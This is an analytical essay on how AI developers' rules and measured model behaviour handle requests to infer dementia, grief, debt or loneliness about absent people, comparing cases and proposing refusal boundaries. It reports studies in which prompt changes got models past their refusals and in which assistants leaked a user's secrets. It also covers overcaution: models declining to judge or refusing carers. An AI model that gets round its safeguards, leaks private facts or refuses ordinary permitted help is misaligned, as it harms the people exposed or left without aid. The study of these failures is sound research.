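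It also gives Claude several things to consider about a possible harm, including:

- how likely the harm is, given the plausible reasons for the request
- how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect
- how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available
- whether the people at risk have consented to it.

The father has not consented, and if his family wrongly decides that he has dementia, he may struggle to get his independence back. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the well-being of people other than its "principals", those whose instructions it follows. So the father's interests count even though he takes no part in the conversation. But he gets less protection than users do, because only they are guaranteed that no business can instruct Claude to help violate their privacy illegally.

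Because Claude usually cannot check who it is talking to, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best for the whole group. Most people who paste in a parent's emails and ask about memory loss are presumably worried about the parent. People who upload thousands of customers' messages and ask who seems confused have more doubtful motives, and each answer would expose many more people. Claude could therefore treat the two requests differently without asking anyone about their motives. This method cannot identify the rare daughter who wants her parent's house, because she would send the same message as everyone else.

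OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much to leave to a model's judgement. OpenAI argues that explicit rules make behaviour more predictable, and that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse. That is a good argument, and anyone can find the conflict over the father's emails because OpenAI published its rules in such detail. But the conflict also shows that rules written for looking up phone numbers and reformatting directories can work badly when a model has to apply them to a question about a man's memory. Anthropic's constitution handles his case more naturally, though Claude's behaviour is harder to predict from it.

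### A licence that names inference

Meta's use policy for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025, is more direct. It forbids users to infer private or sensitive information about individuals, including health information, unless the users have obtained the right to do so under applicable law. The ban covers a salesman who wants to know which customers have dementia. Whether it covers the daughter depends on where she lives and how she got the emails.

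But anyone can download Llama 4 and run it on their own computer, where Meta cannot see what they ask it. A scammer who did that would have little reason to fear losing access.

### The salesman's list

The rules treat the salesman's request differently depending on how he phrases it. In the last column, "banned" means only that he would break Anthropic's terms, and Claude might still comply.

| What the salesman asks for | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Anthropic's usage policy |
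|---|---|---|
| Customers who asked the same question twice | Allowed, as extraction from text he supplied | Banned only if he uses it to exploit them |
| Customers who seem to have dementia | Unclear, for the same reason as the father's emails | Probably banned, as misuse of health data |
| Customers who sound sad | Unclear | Banned, as inferring emotions |
| Customers most likely to buy | Allowed | Banned only if the offer is deceptive or abusive |
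| A letter to each that plays on loneliness | No specific rule, unless the scheme is illegal | Banned, as exploitation or manipulation |

The first row is the most awkward for OpenAI, because the salesman needs only a list of customers who repeat themselves. The model might recognise an illicit purpose if he said he was looking for people who would forget having refused, but he can ask for the list without saying why he wants it.

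The second row is unclear partly because OpenAI's examples are about information leaving an organisation, not about what the organisation learns. In one example, a business asks the model to analyse its customers' feedback and post a summary on a public blog. The model should offer to anonymise the analysis, and check how an outside research service will handle the data. This protects customers from the blog's readers and the research service, but the business can still read everything the customers wrote. The salesman does not plan to publish his list, so the same precautions would not restrict him.

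OpenAI also sets no number of people above which its models should be more careful. In the Spec, the same two rules apply to a request about one father and a request about 10,000 customers. Anthropic's constitution treats the number of people affected as a factor, but its usage policy sets no threshold either.

Neither company has a specific rule against ranking people by how likely they are to respond, which is what Epsilon sold. Anthropic bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or "social behavior" without telling them or getting their consent, but answering a prize letter is not obviously social behaviour. Its ban on scams would cover Epsilon's fraudulent clients once somebody found out what they were mailing. Epsilon's staff could read the letters, but when Anthropic monitors usage, it might see only a spreadsheet of past orders and a request to predict the next ones.

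## How models respond when asked to infer sensitive traits

A developer's rules do not determine how its model will behave, so researchers have to send the model requests and count how often it refuses. In the earliest tests on text, models refused hardly any requests.

### Profiling prompts in 2023

When Staab and colleagues asked nine models to guess Reddit users' age, income and other attributes, they also recorded how often the models refused. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT models never did. Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8% of the prompts, and Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7%.

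Even Google's figure probably overstates how often its models refused because they were asked to profile someone. Many of the refusals involved comments about sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a filter meant for something else. Such a filter would incidentally stop a user from finding out where an abuse victim lives, but it would not protect a man who had written only about his commute.

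GPT-4 also complied when researchers told it to act as a friendly chat partner while secretly working out the user's home, age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played 20 invented users and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 chats, the chat partner's top guesses were right 59% of the time.

Staab and colleagues alerted all four companies before publishing. Their figures are three years old, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would answer the daughter.

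### Guesses from pictures and voices

OpenAI was stricter about photographs. When it made GPT-4's ability to read images widely available, it published a safety report, the *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023). During testing, OpenAI had paid particular attention to several kinds of answer, including guesses about the health of people in uploaded pictures. In one example, a user asked for advice for a woman in a photograph, and the model focused on her weight.

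OpenAI responded by making the model refuse "ungrounded inferences" about people, meaning guesses that the picture cannot support. It called this "a conservative approach" and hoped to allow some answers later where the risk was low. OpenAI also reported that, for such requests, the share of refusals in the "correct refusal style", meaning short and concise, rose from 7.5% to 50%. This figure does not measure how often the model refused.

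OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, which can listen and speak, raised the same question about voices. The *GPT-4o system card* lists ungrounded inferences and "sensitive trait attribution" among the risks its testers explored. According to a Chinese-language explainer, *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to refuse ungrounded inferences, which are guesses that a recording cannot support, but to give hedged answers about sensitive traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent.

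*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) found that simple prompt changes got around these refusals, and GPT-4o then inferred speakers' identity, gender and emotional state with reasonable accuracy.

Asking whether the evidence can support a guess is a sensible start, and it works for the daughter's request. A model can infer something about her father's memory from four hundred emails but almost nothing from a photograph. But this test doesn't stop the salesman, whose evidence may be as good as hers.

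### Refusing to guess, agreeing to draw

Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from faces. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested whether two image models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, would take part in a modern version of it. For ethical reasons, the main experiments used 1,002 computer-generated faces instead of photographs of real people.

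| Request | Gemini refused | GPT refused |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the person in a photo is gay or straight | Consistently | Consistently |
| Say which of two people is more likely to be gay | 92% | 91% |
| Make the person look gay or straight, and of a given race | 5 of 8,016 requests | 1,896 of 8,016 requests (24%) |
| Make the person look as if they have, or don't have, a criminal record | Under 3% | Under 3% |

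The models typically explained that nobody can determine sexual orientation from a photograph, but then generated images that depicted it as if it were visible. Datta and colleagues trained software to tell the "gay" images from the "straight" ones, and it was right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This inconsistency is less alarming than it looks, because altering an invented face exposes nobody. Another experiment comes closer to inferring something about a third party. The researchers gave the models the altered images, without mentioning the alteration, and asked for a short sketch of the person as a character in a novel. The sketches of "gay" faces mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often. A user who uploaded a real photograph with the same request might get guesses about the life of the person in it without asking for any. Similarly, a model that declined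 to say whether the father has dementia might still write a story based on his emails in which an old man keeps losing his keys. The study did not test this.

GPT's refusals to alter images were also inconsistent. It sometimes refused a request and then complied when the researchers repeated it word for word. The 24% in the table counts only requests it still refused after five tries. It refused requests containing the word "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and refused more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or white ones.

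Of these requests, the comparison between two people is the closest to the salesman's, since he wants to know which customers to call first. At a 92% refusal rate, a model would still give him answers about 800 of 10,000 customers. The refusal rate might also be lower for him, because his customers' messages contain real evidence, so a model could not refuse on the grounds that there was none.

### People who appear in someone else's data

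*IDP-Bench* tests whether models notice that one person's data can expose somebody else. Each of its 97 invented scenarios describes a user about to share something that contains information about other people, such as a group photo or meeting notes. The researchers asked eight open models (ones anyone can download) nine questions about each scenario.

Six of the eight models correctly identified the data as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time. They were worse at naming the others affected, and only the largest Llama model got this right more than three-quarters of the time. When asked whether sharing would be appropriate, the two largest Qwen models correctly answered no in 91% to 96% of cases, while the smallest did so in about 65%.

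The correct answer to that last question is always no, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. The smallest model may have benefited from this. It recognised that other people had a stake in the data only 4% of the time, so many of its correct objections can't have been based on that recognition. The benchmark therefore can't detect over-refusal, and training a model to score well on it might produce one that refuses to help the daughter.

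One of its questions asks the model to infer what the data would reveal about the other people. A good inference about a third party counts as a success because a model needs to know what data reveals before it can protect anyone, though the same skill would also help the salesman.

Answering questions about privacy is also different from respecting it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants in a group chat handle their own user's secrets, which one would expect them to guard better than a third party's.

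In each of 562 invented workplace conversations, the assistant speaks for one employee in a team of 20. Its notes on her include both private facts, such as an illness, and preferences, such as avoiding extra work. A colleague then asks it a question, for example about scheduling. A good answer would say that she would rather not take on more work this month, without saying why. The researchers counted an answer as useful if it drew on at least one preference, and as a leak if it stated or strongly implied the private fact.

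| Model | Leaks, no extra instructions | Useful answers | Leaks, strictest privacy instructions | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 75% | 9% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 82% | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69% | 78% | 58% | 73% |

Strict instructions helped the two commercial models a great deal but also led them to give fewer useful answers. The instructions helped the small open model much less, which is unfortunate because people often run small models on their own computers to keep sensitive data private.

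The size of the audience also affected how often models leaked the secret. In a separate comparison, the researchers told each model who should not learn it. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of cases when one colleague would see the reply and in 27% when the whole group would.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models simpler questions, such as who already knew the secret and whether the group should hear it. The strongest models often answered all of these correctly and leaked the secret anyway. This is a reason to distrust benchmarks, such as *IDP-Bench*, that only test whether a model can say what would be appropriate. If assistants are this careless with the person they work for, there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with the father, who has no assistant in the conversation.

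Assistants that can take actions may also refuse less often. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight open models tested refused fewer harmful requests in general when asked to carry them out through a tool. Refusal rates fell by 16 to 84 percentage points.

### What a refusal can cost

A model can harm people by declining to judge them. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this with a guessing game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. One urn holds mostly red chips and another holds mostly blue. The model sees one chip and estimates which urn it came from. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The model states how likely that report is to be true, on a scale where 0.5 means the report is worthless. Reports are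 true 80% of the time, but nobody tells the model this.

The researchers changed only the description of the participant, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran 6,600 sessions on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length. It answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white, often giving impartiality as the reason.

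When Luna did assess a participant, it trusted the Black ones slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. But the declined cases reversed this:

- Black participants: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69
- white participants: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

An auditor who left out the declined cases, as auditors commonly do, would therefore conclude that Luna slightly favours Black participants.

Several models did not show this pattern. Claude Opus 5 never declined, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about three-quarters of the time for both groups, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra declined somewhat more often for white participants. A safety filter blocked 54% of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions before the model could answer, including 66% of those with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one.

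Two obvious remedies made the results worse. When the researchers warned Luna, at its lower reasoning setting, that reports are not always accurate, the share of Black participants it declined rose from 34% to 72%, and the share of white participants rose from 13% to 37%. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined between 63% and 93% of every group. Luna did much better over twelve rounds in which the researchers scored its estimates and showed it after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants fell below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested.

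This experiment is about whether to believe someone, not about inferring a trait. The descriptions covered race, nationality, sex and status, along with trivial details, but not illness or debt. Still, the results suggest a risk for people like the father. Suppose his daughter tells a model that he has dementia and that he accuses his carer of taking his bank card. A model that avoids judging people with dementia might set his accusation aside, as if that were fair to him. He would then lose a chance of help that a man without the diagnosis would have had.

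### A relative who asks for advice

The best evidence on how models treat someone like the daughter comes from an audit of mental-health advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 case descriptions in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. Each version ended with one of five questions, such as what the model would recommend. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models.

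The models seem to have treated a question about a relative much like a question about oneself. They recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. The gap was wider for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which gave this advice to 18% of clinicians and 86% of caregivers.

Caregivers could still usually get substantial answers, but they would have to know to ask about medication. When asked about medication for binge eating, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, to 91% of clinicians and 83% of caregivers. When asked only what they would recommend, the models mentioned the drug to 92% of clinicians, 36% of caregivers and 18% of patients.

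Many of these answers relied on an unstated inference. Of the 17 cases that described a disorder, the caregiver's version named it in only six. The other 11 described only symptoms, such as a wife who had lost her energy and stopped enjoying things, or a brother who washed his hands until they were raw, so a model had to form some idea of what was wrong before recommending a treatment. The audit counted the treatments but did not check whether the models had identified the right condition.

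The advice to see a professional is useful to an honest relative but does not hinder a dishonest one. Anyone can also write like a clinician, and the models gave clinicians more detail. In responses to clinicians, they included a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with 4 of 82 in responses to everyone else. Part of this gap may exist because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis.

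Flathers and colleagues included one case of ordinary grief. In the caregiver's version, a woman's husband died three weeks ago, and her child describes her crying and poor sleep and says the family is worried. When asked the open question, the models recommended an average of 5.0 treatments or resources across the three versions of this case, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. They often suggested supportive therapy. When they mentioned a specialised treatment for complicated grief, they usually added that it was unnecessary for now or only for grief that persisted. This is a sensible way to answer a worried son or daughter because it doesn't treat ordinary grief as an illness.

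### Dementia, loneliness, debt and grief

None of these studies counts how often a model refuses to say whether an absent person has dementia, is lonely, is in debt or is grieving. Such a test may exist elsewhere. The nearest experiments each leave out something important:

| Vulnerability | Nearest experiment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive decline | OpenAI's early look at guesses about health from photographs | Memory, text and a published refusal rate |
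| Loneliness | GPT-5 filled in a questionnaire about Reddit users, in the study by Kim and colleagues | Refusals, since it measured agreement with a human reader |
| Debt | A model guessed at senders' financial distress from messages, in the study by Huang and colleagues | Refusals, and real people |
| Grief | The bereaved mother in the audit by Flathers and colleagues | Any need to infer the grief, since the caregiver states it |

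The experiments on loneliness and debt show that models will sometimes make such inferences, because the researchers could not have scored accuracy if the models had refused every time. GPT-5.4 also answered when researchers asked it to infer mental-health conditions from simulated chats. But a model may answer a prompt that a researcher sends to it directly, outside any product, even if it would not answer the same prompt from a ChatGPT customer.

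Researchers could run the missing test by giving a model a set of emails and varying who is asking, how many people wrote the emails, and whether the request mentions dementia or only asks who repeats himself. They would need to send each request several times, because a model may refuse on one attempt and answer on the next, and to record partial answers separately. They would also need to include requests the model should answer, so that it could not score well by refusing everything.

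Finding the emails would be harder, because few people with dementia can give informed consent to the use of their whole inbox, and the people who wrote to them have not consented either. Invented emails avoid this problem, but whoever writes them may make the signs too obvious, as happened with the simulated support chats. A model might then answer correctly about an invented father when it would refuse or answer wrongly about a real one.

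## What separates the cases, and how a refusal boundary could use it

To test whether models refuse the right requests, someone must first decide which requests they should refuse. Comparing the earlier cases helps, because several used similar data but had very different outcomes.

| Who asks | Tie to the person | Source of the data | How many people | Output | Who receives it | What follows | Can the person contest it? |
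|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter | His child | His emails and bank statements | One | A judgement about his memory | The daughter | A doctor's appointment, or the loss of his bank card | Yes, if she tells him |
| The salesman | Sells to them | Messages to his firm | Thousands | A list of confused customers | The salesman | Sales calls | No |
| A bank screening for dementia | Holds their accounts | Payments | Thousands | A flag | Staff, perhaps including lenders | A phone call, or less credit | Only if the bank tells them |
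| A lender with a customer in debt | She owes it money | Her account | One | A sign of money trouble | The lender | Easier terms, or a costlier loan | Partly, by refusing the loan |
| A Samaritans Radar subscriber | Follows them on Twitter | Public tweets | About 550 | An alert | The subscriber | A kind message, or bullying | No, but they could opt out |
| Epsilon's fraudulent clients | None | Records of past victims | Thousands at a time | A prediction of who will respond | Swindlers | Fraudulent letters | No |
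| Datamasters' customers | None | Unclear | Up to 435,245 | The label "Alzheimer's" | Anyone who pays | Advertising, or worse | No |

Only the way someone uses the inference fully separates protection from exploitation, and a model has to answer before that use happens. The source of the data hardly helps tell them apart, since a bank's fraud staff and its lending department can look at the same payments. A family tie is also a weak guide, because relatives are the people most likely to help and are often the best placed to steal.

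The number of people is more useful. Swindlers want long lists because most people will ignore their messages. But a bank that protects its customers must also check thousands of accounts, so a large number is a reason for caution, not proof of bad intent.

The cases also differ in the form of the output and who receives it. A list of names is useful to someone who will never meet the people on it, whereas a description of one man's emails is mostly useful to someone who knows him. Facebook and Samaritans both looked for signs of suicidal distress, but Facebook sent its alerts to trained reviewers and Samaritans sent them to any follower who signed up.

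People couldn't contest being on Epsilon's or Datamasters' lists, or being flagged by Radar, yet Samaritans meant well. Secrecy is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't establish a bad motive. A model can also reduce secrecy, for example by suggesting that the daughter talk to her father.

### What people accept about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues provide some evidence about which features matter to the people concerned. Each of their 18 American participants rated about twelve inferences about themselves. They had picked half of these, and the researchers' software had picked the other half as especially sensitive. The participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

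Surprise mattered as well as intrusiveness. Average comfort was 4.82 for the 82 inferences that participants found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman didn't dispute the software's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected it to infer that from her chats.

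Participants didn't welcome every accurate inference either. They considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those were not worth the system knowing. They were less comfortable with inferences about their relationships than about their interests, and some worried that advertisers would exploit health conditions or other weak points.

The study does not cover third parties, and its sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. Still, if people dislike unexpected inferences drawn from their own chats, the father would probably dislike one drawn from his emails even more.

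*CIDER* (2026) comes a little closer to his position. It asked participants to judge 60 situations from the viewpoint of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and varied how detailed and how identifiable the information was. But the judgements were about sharing information, not inferring it. A similar study could ask people to imagine being the father, and then the daughter, and compare their answers.

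### A rule about the type of data

A developer could train a model to refuse any question about an absent person's health, grief, debts or loneliness. Users could predict its behavior, auditors could check it easily, and the model wouldn't have to guess anyone's motives. The rule would also block outright requests for a list of people with Alzheimer's. But the model would refuse the daughter, and it would help Epsilon's clients because they asked only which people would answer a letter.

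Such a rule also tends to depend on wording. When Arnold and colleagues asked models why they had declined to assess someone, race appeared as a reason for people described as "Black" but never for people described as "Indigenous", and in Spanish for "afrodescendiente" but not for "negro". The salesman can try to get around the rule by asking who repeats himself instead of who has dementia. The image models that Datta and colleagues tested mostly refused to say which of two people was more likely to be gay, but usually complied with requests to make a face look gay.

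Carers have the best reason to object. A woman looking after a confused parent at midnight may have nobody else to ask, and a refusal would leave her without even the basic advice that sudden confusion can be an emergency. She might then turn to a less careful model.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, describes a user chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age. The model treated this as a request for medical advice. The users and mental-health professionals in the study wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing.

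### A rule about stated purpose

Purpose separates safeguarding from exploitation, so a developer might let users state theirs, but users can lie. A daughter who wants the house can say that she is worried, and the salesman can say that he wants to protect confused customers. British law's safeguarding exceptions also depend on why an organisation needs the data, but unlike a chatbot user, the organisation has to answer to a regulator.

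Models also respond to explanations in unhelpful ways. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of requests for help with scientific misconduct that differed in one feature. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving the document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could easily be chance because it was tested with only 13 edited prompts. Adding the requester's motive raised refusals from 55% to 63%, and spelling out which facts to hide raised them from 49% to 65%, so people seeking help with misconduct are more likely to get it if they explain less.

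Honest people can face the same incentive. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added unverifiable claims of authority to harmless requests that looked risky, and four small open models refused them more often. A real investigator would therefore have got more help by not mentioning the job.

A better approach is to trust some stated purposes more than others. If a salesman says he wants to find customers who will forget that they have already refused, he has no reason to lie, so the model should believe him and decline. If he says he wants to protect these customers, he may be lying, so the model should give an answer that would do little harm if he were.

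### A rule about relationship and scale

Scale is harder to fake than purpose, because the chat shows how many people's messages the user has pasted in. The salesman could split 10,000 customers across thousands of chats, but that takes work and leaves a pattern the developer could detect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in fifty people who ask about a parent's memory wants to exploit the parent. Refusing them all would turn away 49 honest relatives for each dishonest one, who could read the parent's emails without a model anyway. Suppose also that half of the people who upload messages from 10,000 customers want to exploit them. If 5% of the customers are in cognitive decline, each dishonest user could get a list of up to 500 people to cheat. Relatives would have to be dishonest much more often than most people think for the two requests to deserve the same treatment.

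The user's relationship to the person is a much weaker test, because anyone can claim to be someone's daughter, and the person stealing may really be the daughter. A model that applied a rule based on relationship and scale would also refuse to help a bank's fraud team, because its staff are strangers asking about thousands of customers.

### A rule about the form of the answer

A model could instead describe what is in the data and suggest next steps, but never give a diagnosis, score or ranking. This boundary would not depend on the user's motive, and a wrong answer would do less damage.

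OpenAI trains its models in a similar way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the problem with the company's earlier method, which taught a model to judge the request. In the paper's test, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same details when the wording was more suspicious.

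The newer method judges the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, each reply earns a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These invented scores illustrate how that might work for the salesman:

| Reply to the salesman | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
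|---|---|---|---|
| Names the customers who seem confused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Explains how staff can help a confused caller | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It made answers safer when a request could have a good or bad purpose, and more helpful overall. Some of the prompts concerned private data, but more than half were about illicit wrongdoing, so the results are only weak evidence of how the method would handle relatives' questions.

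This rule gets the salesman's case wrong, because a list of customers who repeat themselves contains only observations. An answer can also reveal something without naming it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a second model often inferred a sender's illness or money trouble from replies that never mentioned it. And the rule would stop a fraud team from ranking suspicious payments, which is most of its job.

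### Six requests

Each rule alone would produce these results:

| Request | Type of data | Stated purpose | Relationship and scale | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter asks whether her father has dementia | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Observations only |
| A salesman asks which of 10,000 customers keep repeating themselves | Answer | Answer, if he says he is improving his service | Refuse | Answer |
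| A bank's fraud team asks which payments look like scams | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse to rank |
| A manager asks whether an employee is grieving | Refuse | Answer, if he says he wants to support her | Answer | Observations only |
| A debt collector asks which of 4,000 debtors would pay if pressed | Refuse | Answer, since collecting debts is lawful | Refuse | Refuse to rank |
| A journalist asks whether a politician has dementia | Refuse | Answer | Refuse, as a stranger | Observations only |

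No column gets every case right, so the replies suggested here combine them.

The daughter should get most of what she needs. She is asking about one man, she can check the answer against his emails, and he may need a doctor soon.

> Your father paid one invoice twice, missed three appointments and asked for the same phone number three times in a week. Memory trouble could explain this, but so could an infection, low mood or a new medicine, and you can't tell which from emails. If the change came on over hours or days, he needs medical help today. If it was gradual, you could tell him what you've noticed and offer to go to the doctor with him. I can turn this into a dated list for the appointment.

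If she really wants his house, this gives her little she couldn't have found by reading the emails. It also encourages her to tell him, and he may be able to explain the second payment.

The salesman should get an answer about the messages as a whole, without names.

> I won't pick out customers by how often they repeat themselves, because that could single out people who are confused. I can list the most common questions so you can answer them on your website. I can also write a guide for staff on slowing down or stopping a sale when a caller seems confused.

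A firm with confusing invoices loses almost nothing from a refusal, since it can learn which questions customers repeat without identifying the customers. A firm that wants to protect particular customers loses more, but its staff can still follow the guide during calls.

Refusing the bank's fraud team would be a serious mistake. A developer can verify a bank's identity when the two sign a contract, which is better evidence than a claim in a chat. The team can also look for suspicious payments without judging anyone's memory.

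> I've ranked today's payments by how unusual they are, using the payee, the share of the balance and the number of transfers in the past hour. I haven't estimated any customer's health. Before you release the top twenty, I suggest phoning the customers on the numbers you already hold to ask what the payments are for. I wouldn't use this list for lending decisions.

The phone call gives customers a chance to contest the suspicion before the bank blocks anything.

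A manager who asks an AI model whether an employee is grieving knows her and asks only about her, but he also influences her pay and her next project, so their close relationship doesn't protect her. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work wouldn't stop him, because it doesn't cover text.

> I'd rather not guess why her messages have changed. You could ask her privately how things are going and whether any deadlines should move, without suggesting a reason. If she tells you about a bereavement, your company's leave policy would be a good place to start. If the problem is missed work, I can help you raise it fairly.

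A kind manager can get a better answer by asking the grieving employee, who knows about her loss and can decide whom to tell. The father, by contrast, may not realise that his memory is failing.

The debt collector is asking for something very similar to what Epsilon sold. A model that predicts who will pay under pressure may pick out frightened people rather than people with money to spare.

> I won't rank people by how likely they are to give in to pressure. I can sort the accounts by balance, age of the debt and whether the person disputes it. I can also draft a letter that offers everyone an affordable payment plan and explains where to get free debt advice.

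This may be too strict for a regulated lender, which has to know who can't afford to pay before it can offer them easier terms. A developer could let such a firm assess whether borrowers can afford to pay, under a contract that forbids using the results to decide whom to press hardest for payment.

The journalist's request raises an old dispute in psychiatry. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists who had never formally evaluated Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president, about his mental health and published their opinions. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association declared it unethical for psychiatrists to comment publicly on the mental health of public figures whom they had not examined and who had not consented, according to *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*. IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026) traces the rule to the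 $75,000 libel case that resulted from the magazine's publication.

Psychiatrists may still explain a condition in general terms. The American Medical Association also tells doctors not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined, and a president of the American Psychological Association has supported the rule, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*.

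Not every doctor accepts this restraint. In a statement published by IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons, 36 doctors and other mental-health experts called for the president's removal on medical grounds and argued that his authority over nuclear weapons made the matter urgent (*Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office*, 2026). Reddy (2026), in *Hate Trump all you want*, objects that diagnosing a leader from a distance is bad science. Voters have a strong interest in whether a leader can do the job, but they can judge what he says and does without a diagnosis.

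The Goldwater rule doesn't bind journalists or chatbots, but its reasoning applies to a model that has only transcripts. Refusing the journalist altogether would still be wrong, since checking on politicians is part of a journalist's job. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes, but not consistently, avoided a task because the text contained claims about real people that the model couldn't verify, including allegations against public figures.

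> In these three interviews, the senator gave the wrong year twice and lost the thread of four answers. Tiredness, poor hearing, editing or a memory problem could explain that. I can't diagnose him from transcripts. You could compare these interviews with full recordings from five years ago, ask a specialist what cognitive tests can show, and ask his office whether he has taken one. I'd also give him a chance to respond before you publish.

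### Teaching a model where the boundary is

A developer would probably begin with written principles, because a model trained only on examples may learn the wrong thing from them. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains models using feedback based on three principles. Confidentiality means not sharing information unrelated to the task. Proportionality means sharing no more than the task needs. Consent means sharing depends on whether the person concerned knows and agrees.

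Proportionality suits the daughter's request well because it supports listing the few odd emails and leaving out the rest. A strict reading of consent would stop her from getting any answer, so the developer would have to write an exception for people who may be unable to look after themselves, as British law does.

The next step is to write pairs of prompts that differ in one feature. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) made such pairs by removing whatever should trigger a refusal and keeping the topic and wording as similar as possible. Its topics include requests for personal data, such as someone's phone number.

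Some pairs should teach a model to change its answer, and others should teach it not to:

| First version | Second version | Should the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| One father's emails | 10,000 customers' emails | Yes |
| "I'm worried about him" | "I want him to sign over the house before he notices" | Yes |
| Rank payments by how unusual they are | Rank customers by how forgetful they are | Yes |
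| Which customers seem confused? | Which customers asked the same thing twice? | No |
| A daughter asks | A son asks | No |
| "Dementia" | "Memory trouble" | No |

Paired requests can teach a model only the differences that appear in the requests themselves, so no edit will help it tell an honest daughter from a dishonest one who types the same words.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) shows why training needs examples of requests to answer as well as requests to refuse. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training it on refusals alone raised its refusal rate from 9% to 85% for manipulation requests, but also from 2% to 74% for harmless requests in a standard test.

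They then added pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, the number of harmless requests the model refused fell from about 507 to 64, while the number of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from about 125 to 189. The model wrongly refused about seven fewer harmless requests for each additional harmful request it failed to refuse.

That tradeoff looks good for questions about one parent but much worse for requests like the salesman's, where a single wrong answer can expose hundreds of people. A developer could weight each mistake by how many people it affects and accept more over-refusal as that number grows.

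### Training for privacy and counting both kinds of mistake

Researchers who train models in contextual privacy have mostly tried to stop assistants from telling outsiders too much. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first told models to think about which details a task required. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that this cut one small Mistral model's leakage rate from 47.9% to 28.8%, but also lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3.

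The researchers then rewarded models for finishing the task using only appropriate information. After this training, the Mistral model's leakage rate was 31.1%, and its helpfulness recovered to 1.84. The method didn't work for every model, since a small Llama model's leakage rate rose from 18.2% to 18.5%.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements instead of a fixed list of secrets. Its 599 annotators compared assistants' messages and marked whether each leaked something sensitive or left out something useful. Some of the invented scenarios involve a third party's information, so the dataset is closer than most to the father's situation.

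They used the judgements in two ways to train Nemotron, a small open model. In one, a second model learned to predict people's judgements and then scored Nemotron's messages. In the other, the scoring model read what people had written about earlier messages in the same scenario.

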